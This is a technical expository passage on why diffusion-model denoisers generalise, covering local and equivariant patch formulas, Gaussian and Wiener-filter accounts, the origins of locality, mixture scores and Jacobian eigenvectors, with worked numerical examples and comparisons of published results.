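A convolutional network is local, meaning that each output pixel depends only on the input pixels in a window around it. It is also translation equivariant. Because a convolution uses the same weights at every position, shifting the input picture shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli derived the function with the smallest training loss under locality alone, under equivariance alone, and under both.

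If equivariance is the only constraint, the best function is the empirical score of a training set enlarged to include every shifted copy of every training image. A sampler that follows it can produce only these copies.

Locality makes more difference. A local denoiser observes only the window around pixel p, so its best output under squared error is the average clean value of p given that window. For a finite training set this is

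x̂(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) xᵢ(p), with wᵢ(p) proportional to exp(−Dᵢ(p)²/(2σ²)),

where Dᵢ(p) is the distance between the noisy picture and training image i, measured only inside the window. The estimated score at p is (x̂(p) − y(p))/σ², as usual. The empirical score has one set of weights for the whole picture, whereas here each pixel has its own, so distant pixels can follow different training images.

With both constraints, the formula compares the window with patches from every position in every training image and averages their central pixels. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 51 million such patches. Most real networks fill the space beyond the image's edge with zeros, which marks where the edge is. Kamb and Ganguli therefore compare a window at the edge only with training patches at the same position relative to the edge. They call the local formula the local score machine, and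 the version with both constraints the equivariant local score machine.

### Two halves that follow different training images

In a small example, each image is a strip of six pixels, and the training set has two images, one all black (every pixel −1) and one all white (every pixel +1). If the noisy values in a window sum to S, the formula gives x̂ = tanh(S/σ²), which is the earlier two-point result with a sum in place of a single value. The table uses σ = 1 and windows of three pixels, or two at the ends of the strip.

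| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Sum over the window | −1.6 | −2.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Local estimate | −0.92 | −0.99 | −0.54 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Estimate from the whole strip | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The whole strip adds up to 0.3, so the empirical denoiser slightly favours the white image at every pixel, and the probability flow ends at a copy of it. Under the local formula, the left half moves towards black and the right half towards white, so the flow ends at three black pixels followed by three white ones, a picture that is not in the training set.

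Kamb and Ganguli prove a general rule for such endpoints. If the sampling path converges as the noise goes to zero, each pixel of the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around that pixel. They call such an image a patch mosaic. In the strip, this means no pixel can differ from all its neighbours, so two training images give ten possible pictures. A strip of 32 pixels would allow about 2.7 million.

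The example also shows how locality could produce the curl found in trained networks. Raising pixel 4 changes the estimate for pixel 3 at a rate of 0.71, while raising pixel 3 changes the estimate for pixel 4 at 0.36. For a true score, these rates would be equal. Each pixel's estimate is a slope of some log-density, but different pixels use the densities of different windows, so the combined field need not be the gradient of any single function. A network that approached this formula would have curl even if its training had converged perfectly.

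### How closely the formula matches convolutional networks

The formula does not determine the size of the window, so Kamb and Ganguli estimated it from the trained networks. At each sampling step, they compared a network's noise prediction with the formula's for a range of square windows, then took the median best-fitting size across a set of samples. The windows shrank from a large part of the picture at high noise to 3 by 3 pixels at the end. They therefore fitted one number per step, which they describe as a single time-dependent hyperparameter, and had no theory to predict it.

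They tested an eight-layer ResNet and a U-Net, both without attention. For 100 samples of starting noise, they computed r², which measures how closely the pixels of two pictures agree and equals 1 for a perfect match. The table gives medians, with the result for the empirical score in brackets.

| Training set | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.94 (0.61) | 0.89 (0.70) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.94 (0.68) | 0.93 (0.80) |
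| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 (0.42) | 0.90 (0.41) |
| CelebA faces | 0.96 (0.47) | 0.90 (0.55) |

The figures in brackets show how closely a copy of some training image matches the network's output. On Fashion-MNIST, such a copy reaches 0.80 against the U-Net, presumably because garments of one class look alike, so 0.93 is less impressive there than 0.95 on CIFAR-10. The table compares networks that took 150 sampling steps with a formula that took 20. When the networks also took 20 steps, the CIFAR-10 medians fell to 0.90 for the ResNet and 0.82 for the U-Net, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this drop.

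The formula also reproduces particular mistakes, which is more convincing than the averages. The Fashion-MNIST networks sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same extra limbs from the same noise. The formula offers an explanation, since the windows are less than about five pixels wide late in sampling, so the update in one part of the picture can't depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere.

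Which formula fit better sometimes depended on the architecture. On faces, the ResNet's images fit the formula with both constraints best, while the U-Net's fit the purely local formula better (0.90 against 0.85), in which a patch can match only patches from the same position. Each output pixel in the ResNet can depend on at most a 17-by-17 window, which does not reach the edges of a 32-by-32 picture when the pixel is near the centre. The U-Net's windows can cover the whole picture, including its edges, so the network can determine each pixel's position. This helps with faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places.

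These results compactly describe what small convolutional networks compute from input to output, but not how their hidden layers compute it. The ResNet can't be carrying out the formula literally, because the formula uses the CIFAR-10 images at every step, and the roughly 3.5 million weights in the network's main layers, even at 32 bits each, hold less than a tenth as much data as those images. The network must use some shorter procedure that gives nearly the same results, but the comparison doesn't identify it. Since the same formula fits two architectures, we also can't infer from it what any particular layer of either one does.

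### Patch averages in other architectures

Architectures other than convolutional networks can also produce this behaviour. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared the empirical denoiser with four networks trained on CIFAR-10, two U-Nets with attention and two transformers. All four came close to the empirical denoiser at very low and very high noise but departed from it between σ of about 0.3 and 10, where they made visibly similar errors.

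They then measured how strongly each output pixel of one of the U-Nets responds to each input pixel. At σ = 0.03, a 3-by-3 patch around the output pixel accounted for half of the total sensitivity, while at σ = 30 it took a 13-by-13 patch. The empirical denoiser isn't more sensitive to nearby pixels, because its weights depend on distances computed over the whole picture.

A network could rely on patches and still have a low training loss. When a training image has only a little noise added, even a small patch is enough to identify the image, so the average over matching patches agrees with the full empirical denoiser. At very high noise, all training images have nearly equal weight and the two agree again. They differ along sampling paths, where for σ below 3 the network's output was closer to the patch averages than to the empirical denoiser's output. This fits Song and colleagues' account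 of selective underfitting and adds a concrete proposal for what networks do off the shells.

Niedoba and colleagues combined the patch averages into a complete denoiser by averaging them wherever patches overlap. One version uses square patches, and another bases each patch's shape on the measured sensitivity of a trained network.

### What the mean and covariance already predict

An even simpler formula ignores individual training images and uses only their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. If the data were Gaussian, the score would be

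(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(μ − y),

where I is the identity matrix. The corresponding denoiser is the Wiener filter, which is also the best linear denoiser for data of any shape. It splits the picture into principal components, uncorrelated patterns ranked by how much the training images vary along them. Along a component with variance λ, it multiplies the distance from the mean by λ/(λ + σ²), so it keeps the patterns that stand out from the noise and suppresses the rest.

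With this score, the sampling path has an exact solution. Along a component with variance λ, the probability flow becomes dy/dσ = σ(y − μ)/(λ + σ²), so the distance from the mean shrinks in proportion to √(λ + σ²). In the denoised picture, the component has reached √(λ/(λ + σ²)) of its final strength, which is 71 per cent when σ² = λ. A pattern with variance 100 reaches that level at σ = 10, and one with variance 1 reaches it only at σ = 1. In photographs, the high-variance patterns are broad areas of light and dark, so these form before the fine detail, as Ho and colleagues observed.

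*The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2025) compared this score with those of networks trained on small photographs, faces and animals. The Gaussian formula explained over 99 per cent of the learned field when σ was above about 1, and its exact solution almost perfectly matched the first 15 to 30 per cent of sampling steps. Replacing these steps with the exact solution and using the network for the rest kept FID within 3 per cent of the full sampler's.

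The 99 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because at high noise nearly all of the score is the term −y/σ², which any reasonable formula contains. For typical photographs with pixel values scaled between −1 and 1, a denoiser that always returned the mean image would leave at most about 0.25 per cent of the score unexplained at σ = 10. The tracked sampling steps are better evidence because errors in the denoised image accumulate across them.

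After those early steps, the network departs from the Gaussian formula. Wang and Vastola found the same order during training. At lower noise levels, the learned field first approached the Gaussian score, then moved away from it as the network learned finer structure.

Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, also look for a short description of the high-noise stage, but start from Kamb and Ganguli's two constraints. They write the change of the picture at each point as a series in the local pixel value and its spatial derivatives. They then argue that only two terms matter over long distances, one that smooths the picture and one proportional to the cube of the pixel value. The argument assumes that the data look the same when rotated or when black and white are swapped. A few coefficients then replace the sum over millions of patches.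 The theory predicts how mutual information, the amount that one pixel's value reveals about another's, spreads across the picture, and small networks trained on a toy grid and on MNIST matched the prediction.

### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolution, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. They point out that transformers have no built-in locality and that a U-Net's window can cover the entire picture, yet both kinds of network generate new images. They also object that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the window in the same networks they wanted to explain.

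Their alternative explanation is that networks respond to nearby pixels because nearby pixels are correlated in photographs. The Wiener filter behaves the same way, even though it has no architecture. For two neighbouring pixels with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the best linear formula for denoising one of them at σ = 0.1 multiplies its own noisy value by 0.95 and its neighbour's by 0.04. At σ = 1 the multipliers are 0.37 and 0.28. With little noise a pixel's own value is nearly enough, but with more noise it helps to average over neighbours, so the effective window widens as it does in trained networks. An uncorrelated pixel would get a multiplier of zero at any noise level.

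If correlation is the cause, then data with long-range correlations should produce networks with long-range sensitivity. Lukoianov and colleagues found this on CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits in which the two eyes tend to match. The trained network's sensitivity was no longer local and reflected correlations across the eyes. They also edited training images, imperceptibly to a viewer, to plant correlations between distant pixels. Networks trained on the edited images developed the planted pattern in their sensitivity. Only the data changed, so the result shows that data statistics can shape the window. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* also bases its account of local denoisers on the data, using the concept of phases from physics.

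Data statistics can't fully explain locality, because the same training images also determine the empirical denoiser, which depends on every pixel and achieves the lowest training loss. The Wiener filter is local only because it is linear and so can use only means and covariances. Locality therefore requires both correlated data and a constraint that stops the network from fitting the training set more closely. Lukoianov and colleagues make a good case that this constraint need not be convolution, and the similar errors of U-Nets and transformers on CIFAR-10 support them. Architecture still has some effect, since different formulas fit the ResNet and the U-Net best on the same faces. In the revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues allow that architecture affects image quality, but say its primary role is to capture locality patterns already in the data.

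### Pixels and tokens with a few possible values

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, carry the patch formula over to discrete data. Under uniform noise, each symbol keeps its value with probability α, and otherwise changes to one drawn at random from K possible values. The best local and equivariant denoiser again averages over training patches, but the weight of a patch now depends on the Hamming distance h, the number of positions at which it disagrees with the noisy window:

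weight = exp(−βh), with β = ln(1 + αK/(1 − α)).

For black-and-white pictures (K = 2) at α = 0.5, β is ln 3, so each disagreement divides a patch's weight by three.

This test needs no calibrated window because the network's designer chooses the window size. Bechara and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 5,000 images and compared the networks' single predictions, not complete generated pictures, with the formula's. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel limited to eight values, the network and the formula agreed on the most probable value 92 per cent of the time for 3-by-3 windows, 89 per cent for 5-by-5 and 82 per cent for 7-by-7. Larger windows have far more possible contents than the training images can cover. Even a 3-by-3 window has 134 million possible contents, while 5,000 images of this size supply about 5 million patches. The discrepancy shrank with more training images.

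Masked diffusion is harder to describe with a formula. A visible symbol is certainly correct, so the exact formula uses only training patches that match the window at every visible position, and is undefined when no patches do. Trained networks still produce sensible outputs in those cases, so Bechara and colleagues restored the smooth weights and fitted β to each network. On the CIFAR-10 images with 5-by-5 windows, this cut the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between formula and network from 4.20 to 0.11. For 3-by-3 windows on MNIST, the exact formula was slightly better. Because β is fitted and not derived, the masked version of the formula describes the networks' behaviour more than it explains it. The experiments used images whose pixels take few possible values, so they don't show whether language models work this way.

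### Networks with attention

Self-attention violates the locality assumption, but Kamb and Ganguli also applied their formula to a published CIFAR-10 U-Net with attention, reusing the window sizes they had calibrated on the ResNet. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the empirical score. Some of the network's images were incoherent and closely matched the formula's. Others were coherent and looked little like the formula's. In the largest group, the network's image looked like the formula's patchwork turned into a recognizable object, often with a sharper outline and a smoother background.

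Attention may not explain the whole difference between 0.77 and the convolutional results, because the network with attention came from another project, with different training, and its window sizes were borrowed. A clean comparison would require training the same U-Net with and without attention and calibrating the formula for each.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, compared the images from most of the rival formulas with those from a U-Net with attention, starting each from the same 1,000 samples of noise. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. In the last row, a second, separately trained U-Net replaces the formula.

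| Method | r² | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical score | −0.14 | 17.90 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Local patches | 0.58 | 7.17 |
| Local and equivariant patches | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Overlapping patches shaped by network sensitivity | 0.67 | 4.18 |
| Patches shaped by pixel correlations | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Patches with fitted weights and synthetic images | 0.76 | 3.70 |
| Second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |

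The ranking depends on the measure. By r², the Wiener filter beats every earlier patch formula, in line with what Lukoianov and colleagues had reported. By squared error, two of the patch formulas beat it by a wide margin, which is closer to Wang and Vastola, who say that local formulas predict images better than their own Gaussian one. The filter's pictures are over-saturated, while the patch formulas' pictures have the right overall layout but rough detail. The r² values also aren't directly comparable with those of Kamb and Ganguli, whose tables label r² as a correlation. A squared correlation can't be negative, so the two papers may define r² differently.

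The best formula in the table lacks some of the simplicity that made the approach attractive. Earlier formulas either include a pixel in a comparison or leave it out. Niedoba and colleagues gave each pixel a variable weight and fitted the weights to a trained network's outputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this allows about 6.3 million fitted weights at each noise level. They also doubled the set of source images by adding samples from a diffusion model. Adding shifted copies of training images, as equivariance would suggest, helped at low noise but not consistently at higher levels.

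Even so, this formula reaches only 0.76, while two separately trained networks agree at 0.93. Most of what the formula misses can't be an accident of one training run, because the second network reproduces it. The missing part includes the coherence of whole objects, which takes more than connecting distant pixels. The Wiener filter connects them, but it uses the same multipliers for every picture. The patch formulas adapt to the picture, but only by comparing it with training patches inside a fixed window or mask. Attention can both connect distant pixels and adapt to the picture, since it computes from each input which distant positions matter. Niedoba and colleagues suggest that future formulas could take a step in this direction by using comparison weights that change with the noisy image.

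## What the score view implies for hidden layers

Kamb and Ganguli's formula matches the images that two architectures generate, but it doesn't describe the hidden layers of either. Another approach is to assume that a network's output is exactly a score and work out what this requires of its activations. This assumption limits what information the layers can discard and gives an exact meaning to how the output changes with the input, though it determines almost nothing about individual activations.

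### Many networks with the same output

Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on their weighted input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(w·x + b) and feeds the next layer through an outgoing weight v. If we multiply w and b by 10 and divide v by 10, the activation becomes ten times as large for every input, but the next layer receives the same value:

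(v/10) × ReLU(10(w·x + b)) = v × ReLU(w·x + b).

We can also swap two units together with their weights, or replace one unit with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. Swapping changes the positions of the activations, and copying changes how many units are active. The output stays the same for every input, so we can't distinguish these networks by measuring the learned field. A trained network has definite activations, but an activation of 5 in unit 17 means nothing by itself. The activation multiplied by its outgoing weight is more informative, because rescaling leaves this product unchanged.

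Transformers often use smooth units that we can't rescale without changing the network's output, though we can still reorder them. Their attention layers allow more kinds of change. Standard self-attention measures relevance by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If we multiply all queries by any invertible matrix and all keys by the transpose of its inverse, every dot product stays the same. This can mix the numbers within each vector, so the score function doesn't determine directions in these layers either.

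Treating the output as a flow velocity leaves the hidden layers just as unconstrained. The sampler can convert the output to a velocity after the last layer, without changing any activation. A network trained to predict velocity from the start may end up with different weights, but permuted and rescaled versions of those weights produce the same velocity.

### How class information enters the score

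Suppose the data contain several classes, such as faces with glasses and faces without. Let class k make up a share πₖ of the data and have the noisy density pₖ. The density of all noisy images is then p = Σₖ πₖpₖ, with the same shares at every noise level. Taking the gradient and dividing by p gives

∇log p(y) = Σₖ [πₖpₖ(y)/p(y)] × ∇log pₖ(y).

By Bayes' rule, the factor in brackets is P(k|y), the probability of class k given the noisy input y. The score of a mixture is therefore the sum of the class scores, each weighted by P(k|y). Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, use this identity for two classes of any shape.

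In the two-point example, the classes are the numbers +1 and −1, with scores (1 − y)/σ² and (−1 − y)/σ². Their weighted sum is

[P(+1|y) − P(−1|y) − y]/σ²,

so the term tanh(y/σ²) in the earlier formula is the difference between the two class probabilities. It acts as a soft class label, close to +1 or −1 when the class is clear and close to 0 when it isn't.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, extend the example to whole pictures. In one class every pixel has mean +1, and in the other every pixel has mean −1. Within a class, the pixels vary independently with variance 1. In the notation y = x + σε, the score at pixel i is

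[tanh(S/(1 + σ²)) − yᵢ]/(1 + σ²),

where S is the sum of all the noisy pixels. The rest of the picture affects pixel i only through S, which works like a vote on the class.

Local denoisers can go wrong here because they use only nearby pixels. Liu and colleagues calculated an example with 400 pixels, in which a 16-pixel patch has 80 surrounding pixels. The other 304 pixels add the most information about the patch, beyond what its surroundings provide, at a noise level equivalent to σ of about 7.3. At that level, the best guess of the class is right 55 per cent of the time from a single pixel, 91 per cent from the patch and its surroundings, and 99.7 per cent from the whole image. Liu and colleagues also prove more generally that, if the class explains at least a fixed fraction of the dependence between distant regions, local context can be insufficient only in the range of noise levels over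 which the class becomes uncertain.

They looked for a related effect in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a text-to-image transformer. They compared its normal predictions with those it made when each image token could attend only to a 15-by-15 block of image tokens around it. If the prompt supplies information that a patch would otherwise get from distant parts of the picture, limiting attention should change the predictions less with a prompt than without one. Across 64 scenes, the gap between the two predictions was 21 per cent smaller with short prompts than with no prompt, and 24 per cent smaller with long ones.

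This fits the idea that the text description and distant image tokens supply some of the same information, but the test is indirect. The limit applied to attention within each of the 24 blocks separately, so information could still cross the picture in several steps or through the text tokens. The network was also never trained under this limit, so its restricted output may not be the score of a local patch.

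### Where the class affects the output

With two classes, A and B, we can rewrite the identity as

score = score of B + P(A|y) × (score of A − score of B).

If the two class scores agree at a pixel, an ideal network's output there doesn't depend on the class, even if the class is easy to recognize.

Even where they differ, the network may need very little class information. *Learning general Gaussian mixtures with efficient score matching* (2024) shows that removing a distant component from a Gaussian mixture changes the score by an exponentially small amount. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same effect for denoisers. Near a well-separated cluster, the mixture's denoiser behaves like the denoiser for that cluster alone. The network then has to respond correctly to the local structure, but it doesn't need a graded estimate of the class probabilities.

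The class proportions show how this depends on the noise level. If +1 makes up 80 per cent of the two-point data instead of half, the soft label becomes tanh(y/σ² + 0.69). At y = 1, this changes the denoised estimate only from 0.9993 to 0.9998 when σ = 0.5, but from 0.24 to 0.74 when σ = 2. Dennehy and colleagues make the same point with Gaussians, whose scores reveal the class proportions much more clearly once noise makes the classes overlap.

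At very high noise, the input carries little information about the class, so the class probabilities stay close to the overall proportions. With equal proportions and σ = 20, an input of 20 gives a soft label of only 0.05. So in this example, the input's evidence about its class matters most at intermediate noise levels, where the class is neither obvious nor nearly impossible to infer.

The identity also limits what information a network can discard. In Liu and colleagues' example, two noisy pictures agree near a pixel but differ elsewhere, so that one probably belongs to the positive class and the other to the negative one. The ideal outputs at that pixel differ, so any set of activations that carries all the influence of the distant pixels must also differ between the two pictures. The tokens after a transformer block form such a set, but a U-Net's bottleneck does not, because skip connections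 bypass it.

But we can't use the identity to find out which categories a network uses, because it holds for every way of dividing the data. We could divide the faces by glasses, by lighting, or into one class per training image, which gives the formula for the empirical score. For the same set of images, all these sums equal the same score. A network that outputs this score satisfies every version of the identity, and it doesn't have to compute any of the probabilities as a separate step.

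### Why a class needs no unit or direction

A designer could build the class probabilities into the hidden layer. *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians Using Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that a network with one hidden layer of k softmax units can represent the ideal function for a mixture with k components. In the two-point example, a single tanh unit could hold the soft label.

Other networks can produce the same output without any single unit that computes the soft label, tanh(u), where u = y/σ². For example, ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1 roughly follows tanh(u), and more ReLU units can make the match as close as we like. At u = 5 the two units output 6 and 4, and at u = 10 they output 11 and 9, although the soft label is almost exactly 1 in both cases. Neither unit holds the label on its own, but a linear readout (a weighted sum plus a constant) can recover it from their difference.

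Even a linear readout may fail if the classes differ in how they vary. Consider pictures of two pixels with two equally common classes. In class A, the left pixel is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the right pixel is always zero. In class B, the two pixels swap roles. At σ = 1 the ideal denoised picture is

(0.8 × P(A|y) × y₁, 0.8 × P(B|y) × y₂),

with P(A|y) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.4(y₁² − y₂²))).

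For the noisy picture (2, 1), the probability of A is 0.77 and the denoised picture is (1.23, 0.19). For (−2, −1), the probability is the same and the denoised picture is (−1.23, −0.19). The squares arise because the classes have different covariances. *Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general formula, a softmax of quadratic functions of the input.

A network of tanh units without bias terms can approximate this denoiser as closely as we like over any bounded range of inputs. Reversing the sign of the picture reverses the sign of every activation in it. The values of a linear readout with constant c for a picture and its reverse therefore average c. This c must be above the readout's threshold to put both (2, 1) and (−2, −1) in class A, and below it to put both (1, 2) and (−1, −2) in class B. So no linear readout of any layer can classify all four correctly, even though the output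 depends on the class probability throughout.

A ReLU network can avoid this problem with four first-layer units that hold the positive and negative parts of each pixel. A weighted sum of these units gives |y₁| − |y₂|, which is positive exactly when class A is more probable. Whether a linear direction for the class exists can therefore depend on the type of unit. If researchers find such a direction in a trained network, they have learned something that does not follow from the score.

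### The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser

The derivatives of the output are much less ambiguous. Raising y slightly in some direction changes the weights of the clean images in the ideal denoiser's average, E[x|y]. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of the log of the weight on x is

(x − y)/σ² − ∇log p(y) = (x − E[x|y])/σ²,

where the last step uses Tweedie's formula. Clean images that lie further in the direction of the change gain weight, and the others lose it. Multiplying this gradient by x and averaging gives

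Jacobian of the ideal denoiser = Cov[x|y]/σ².

The covariance matrix Cov[x|y] describes how the possible clean images vary around their mean. We can check the formula on the two-point example at y = 0.5. A variable that equals +1 or −1 with mean m has variance 1 − m². The table compares this variance, divided by σ², with the slope of the denoiser between y = 0.49 and y = 0.51.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
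|---|---|---|
| Denoised estimate m | 0.964 | 0.124 |
| Posterior variance, 1 − m² | 0.071 | 0.985 |
| Variance divided by σ² | 0.283 | 0.246 |
| Measured slope | 0.283 | 0.246 |

The slope is greatest at y = 0, where the two clean values are equally probable. When σ = 0.5, the slope there is 4, so the denoiser magnifies a small change in the input fourfold.

For images, the eigenvectors of this Jacobian are independent patterns along which the possible clean images vary. The eigenvalue of each pattern is the variance along it divided by σ². If the data fall into classes, the covariance splits into the average covariance within the classes and a part that comes from the differences between their denoised images. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) shows this for Gaussian mixtures. When the class is uncertain and those images differ strongly, a leading eigenvector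 may point roughly from one class's denoised image to another's. This direction is in image space and need not correspond to a direction in any hidden layer.

If a layer carries all the information, the chain rule gives the Jacobian as a sum with one term per activation in that layer. Each term multiplies the activation's response to the input by its effect on the output. Rescaling a unit cancels out in this product, but many different sets of terms can add up to the same covariance, so the ideal score determines the sum but not what each unit contributes.

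### What trained networks' Jacobians look like

The formula is exact only for the ideal denoiser, and a small error in the output can hide a large error in its derivatives. An error of 0.01 × sin(100y) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. The training loss does constrain the average of the Jacobian's trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* includes the formula:

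mean squared error = E[2σ² × trace + ‖y − denoised y‖²] − σ²d,

where d is the number of pixel values. This penalizes a denoiser that responds to too many directions, but it doesn't fix the individual eigenvalues or eigenvectors.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the eigenvectors of their U-Net trained on 100,000 faces. For a noisy test face, the eigenvectors were oscillating patterns that ran along the contours and across the smooth areas. Patterns with smaller eigenvalues oscillated faster. They call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases because the patterns follow the shapes in each image. Most of the clean face lay in the few patterns that the denoiser preserved.

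Such a basis suits some images very well. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also generated pictures made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. Theory gives the fastest rate at which the error on such pictures can fall as the noise decreases, and the networks came close to it. At that rate, for one degree of smoothness, halving the noise should divide the squared error by about three.

They then tested images for which a different basis would be better. For a single picture shown at different brightnesses, an ideal denoiser needs to preserve only one pattern, the picture itself. The trained network found this pattern but also preserved oscillating ones, which let extra noise through. For pictures of discs, the extra patterns it preserved were also waves, along the disc's edge and in the background. The ideal eigenvalues of these extra patterns are practically zero, so the data's score can't account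 for them, and they must come from the architecture or the training.

In another test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on the scrambled faces, since it could unscramble them first. The network did much worse. When the researchers unscrambled its eigenvectors, they still saw harmonic patterns, but these were noisier and less well aligned with the face. Some of the structure therefore comes from the data even when neighbouring pixels no longer belong together, but the network works best when they do. The researchers suggest that convolutions, whose natural patterns are sinusoids, produce the harmonic patterns, and that ReLU units adapt them to the contours.

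Their networks also had no added constants. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, and the denoised image equals the Jacobian times the noisy image. The denoiser then shrinks the image along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. An ideal denoiser for a known noise level need not work this way. In the two-point example at σ = 0.5 and y = 0.5, the slope times the input is 0.14, while the denoised value is 0.96. The shrinkage description therefore depends on the architecture, unlike the covariance formula.

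An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, found similar harmonic patterns in a standard colour U-Net but not in a diffusion transformer that worked directly on pixels. The transformer's eigenvectors looked like random sparse patterns, whether it had trained on 10 images or 100,000. It still generalized well. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the gap between its denoising quality on training and test images was smaller than that of a U-Net using the same amount of computation. Harmonic eigenvectors are therefore not necessary for generalization. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) also reports that this line of work found no obvious regularities in transformer eigenvectors.

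If both architectures had learned the population score and its derivatives exactly, their Jacobians would match. But they can denoise similarly well without matching Jacobians, as the small ripple illustrates. Small errors can also rotate eigenvectors into one another when their eigenvalues are nearly equal. The difference between the two architectures' Jacobians shows that at least one of them has inaccurate derivatives, but not which one.

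Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared the Jacobian eigenvalues of three SiT transformers trained on ImageNet latents. The models that generated better images had larger leading eigenvalues, even though their denoising errors were hard to tell apart. Training methods that strengthened the responses measured by these eigenvalues, or suppressed irrelevant ones, also improved the generated images. Increasing the eigenvalues can help only to a point, because the ideal values equal a fixed variance divided by σ², up to the scaling of the noisy input.

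Their eigenvalues also don't measure local slopes exactly. They estimated each response by moving the latent a distance of 1, which was larger than the typical noise in any one direction at every noise level they tested. In the two-point example at σ = 0.5, the slope at zero is 4, but the average slope between 0 and 1 is about 1. The ranking of the models is still evidence that they respond differently to changes of this size.

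None of these measurements shows how the hidden layers produce the eigenvectors. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) found contour-following waves in U-Nets and in a simpler model based on sparse coding, which builds images from a small number of active elements. In the simpler model, a local change spreads only along the active contour, and many such responses combine to produce the waves. The paper describes the way standard networks produce the waves as a black box.

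### Does an exact gradient allow only one feature?

One theorem appears to connect the score directly to hidden features. In *On approximating ∇f with neural networks*, Saremi (2019) argues that a feedforward network with more than one hidden layer can output an exact gradient only if its first hidden layer represents a single feature, which would mean that all first-layer units respond to the same direction in the input. Horvat and Pfister cite the result as a strong argument for building the gradient into the network.

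The limit does not apply to networks with one hidden layer. Let the rows of a matrix W be the patterns to which the units respond, and let f act on each unit separately. If each unit adds the same pattern to the output that it responds to in the input, the network computes

output = Wᵀf(Wx).

If a network with one hidden layer computes Wᵀf(Wx), its Jacobian is WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of f. This matrix is always symmetric, so the output is an exact gradient for any number of features. The two-point denoiser has this form, with W = 1/σ and f(z) = σ × tanh(z/σ). Saremi allows this form and also allows each unit its own scaling factor.

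With two hidden layers, the Jacobian is a sum over paths. Each path runs from input j through a first-layer unit m and a second-layer unit n to output i. Saremi requires the weights along every path from j to i to match those along the reversed path from i to j, with the same m and n:

vᵢₙ × uₙₘ × wₘⱼ = vⱼₙ × uₙₘ × wₘᵢ.

Here w, u and v are the weights of the first, middle and last layers. Cancelling uₙₘ implies that every second-layer unit's output pattern is parallel to every first-layer unit's input pattern, so all the input patterns are parallel.

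The cancellation fails if uₙₘ is zero. If each second-layer unit receives input from only one first-layer unit, the two layers act as a single function f on each feature, and tying the first and last weights gives Wᵀf(Wx) again. This network has two hidden layers and can have any number of features, and its output is an exact gradient. Such zeros are common in practice because a convolution connects each position only to its neighbours.

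The theorem can also fail when none of the middle weights is zero, because the contributions of different paths can balance. Take two inputs and let the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). Let the second layer compute

g₁ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂).

Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, the second pair of ReLUs changes nothing. The output layer can then recover h₁ as (2g₁ − g₂)/3 and h₂ as (2g₂ − g₁)/3. The output is the gradient of ½h₁² + ½h₂², although the first layer has two perpendicular features.

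Saremi tries to cover ReLU by treating it as the limit of smooth functions, but a restriction that holds for each smooth function need not hold in the limit. He also excludes exceptional weight settings that would practically never arise at random. That exclusion is hard to justify here, because the same is true of weights that satisfy the tied-weight condition.

The theorem's path-by-path condition rules out many arrangements of weights, but it applies only to exact gradients. A network can come very close to a gradient field while its Jacobian remains slightly asymmetric, so Saremi's further conclusion, that an ordinary network of finite width can't even approximate the gradient of a deep scalar network, doesn't follow. *To smooth a cloud or to pin it down* (2023) proves, under smoothness assumptions, that networks of moderate size can approximate a diffusion model's score to any chosen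 accuracy. The curl that Vuong and colleagues measured is consistent with such an approximation and gives no reason to expect only one feature in the first layer.

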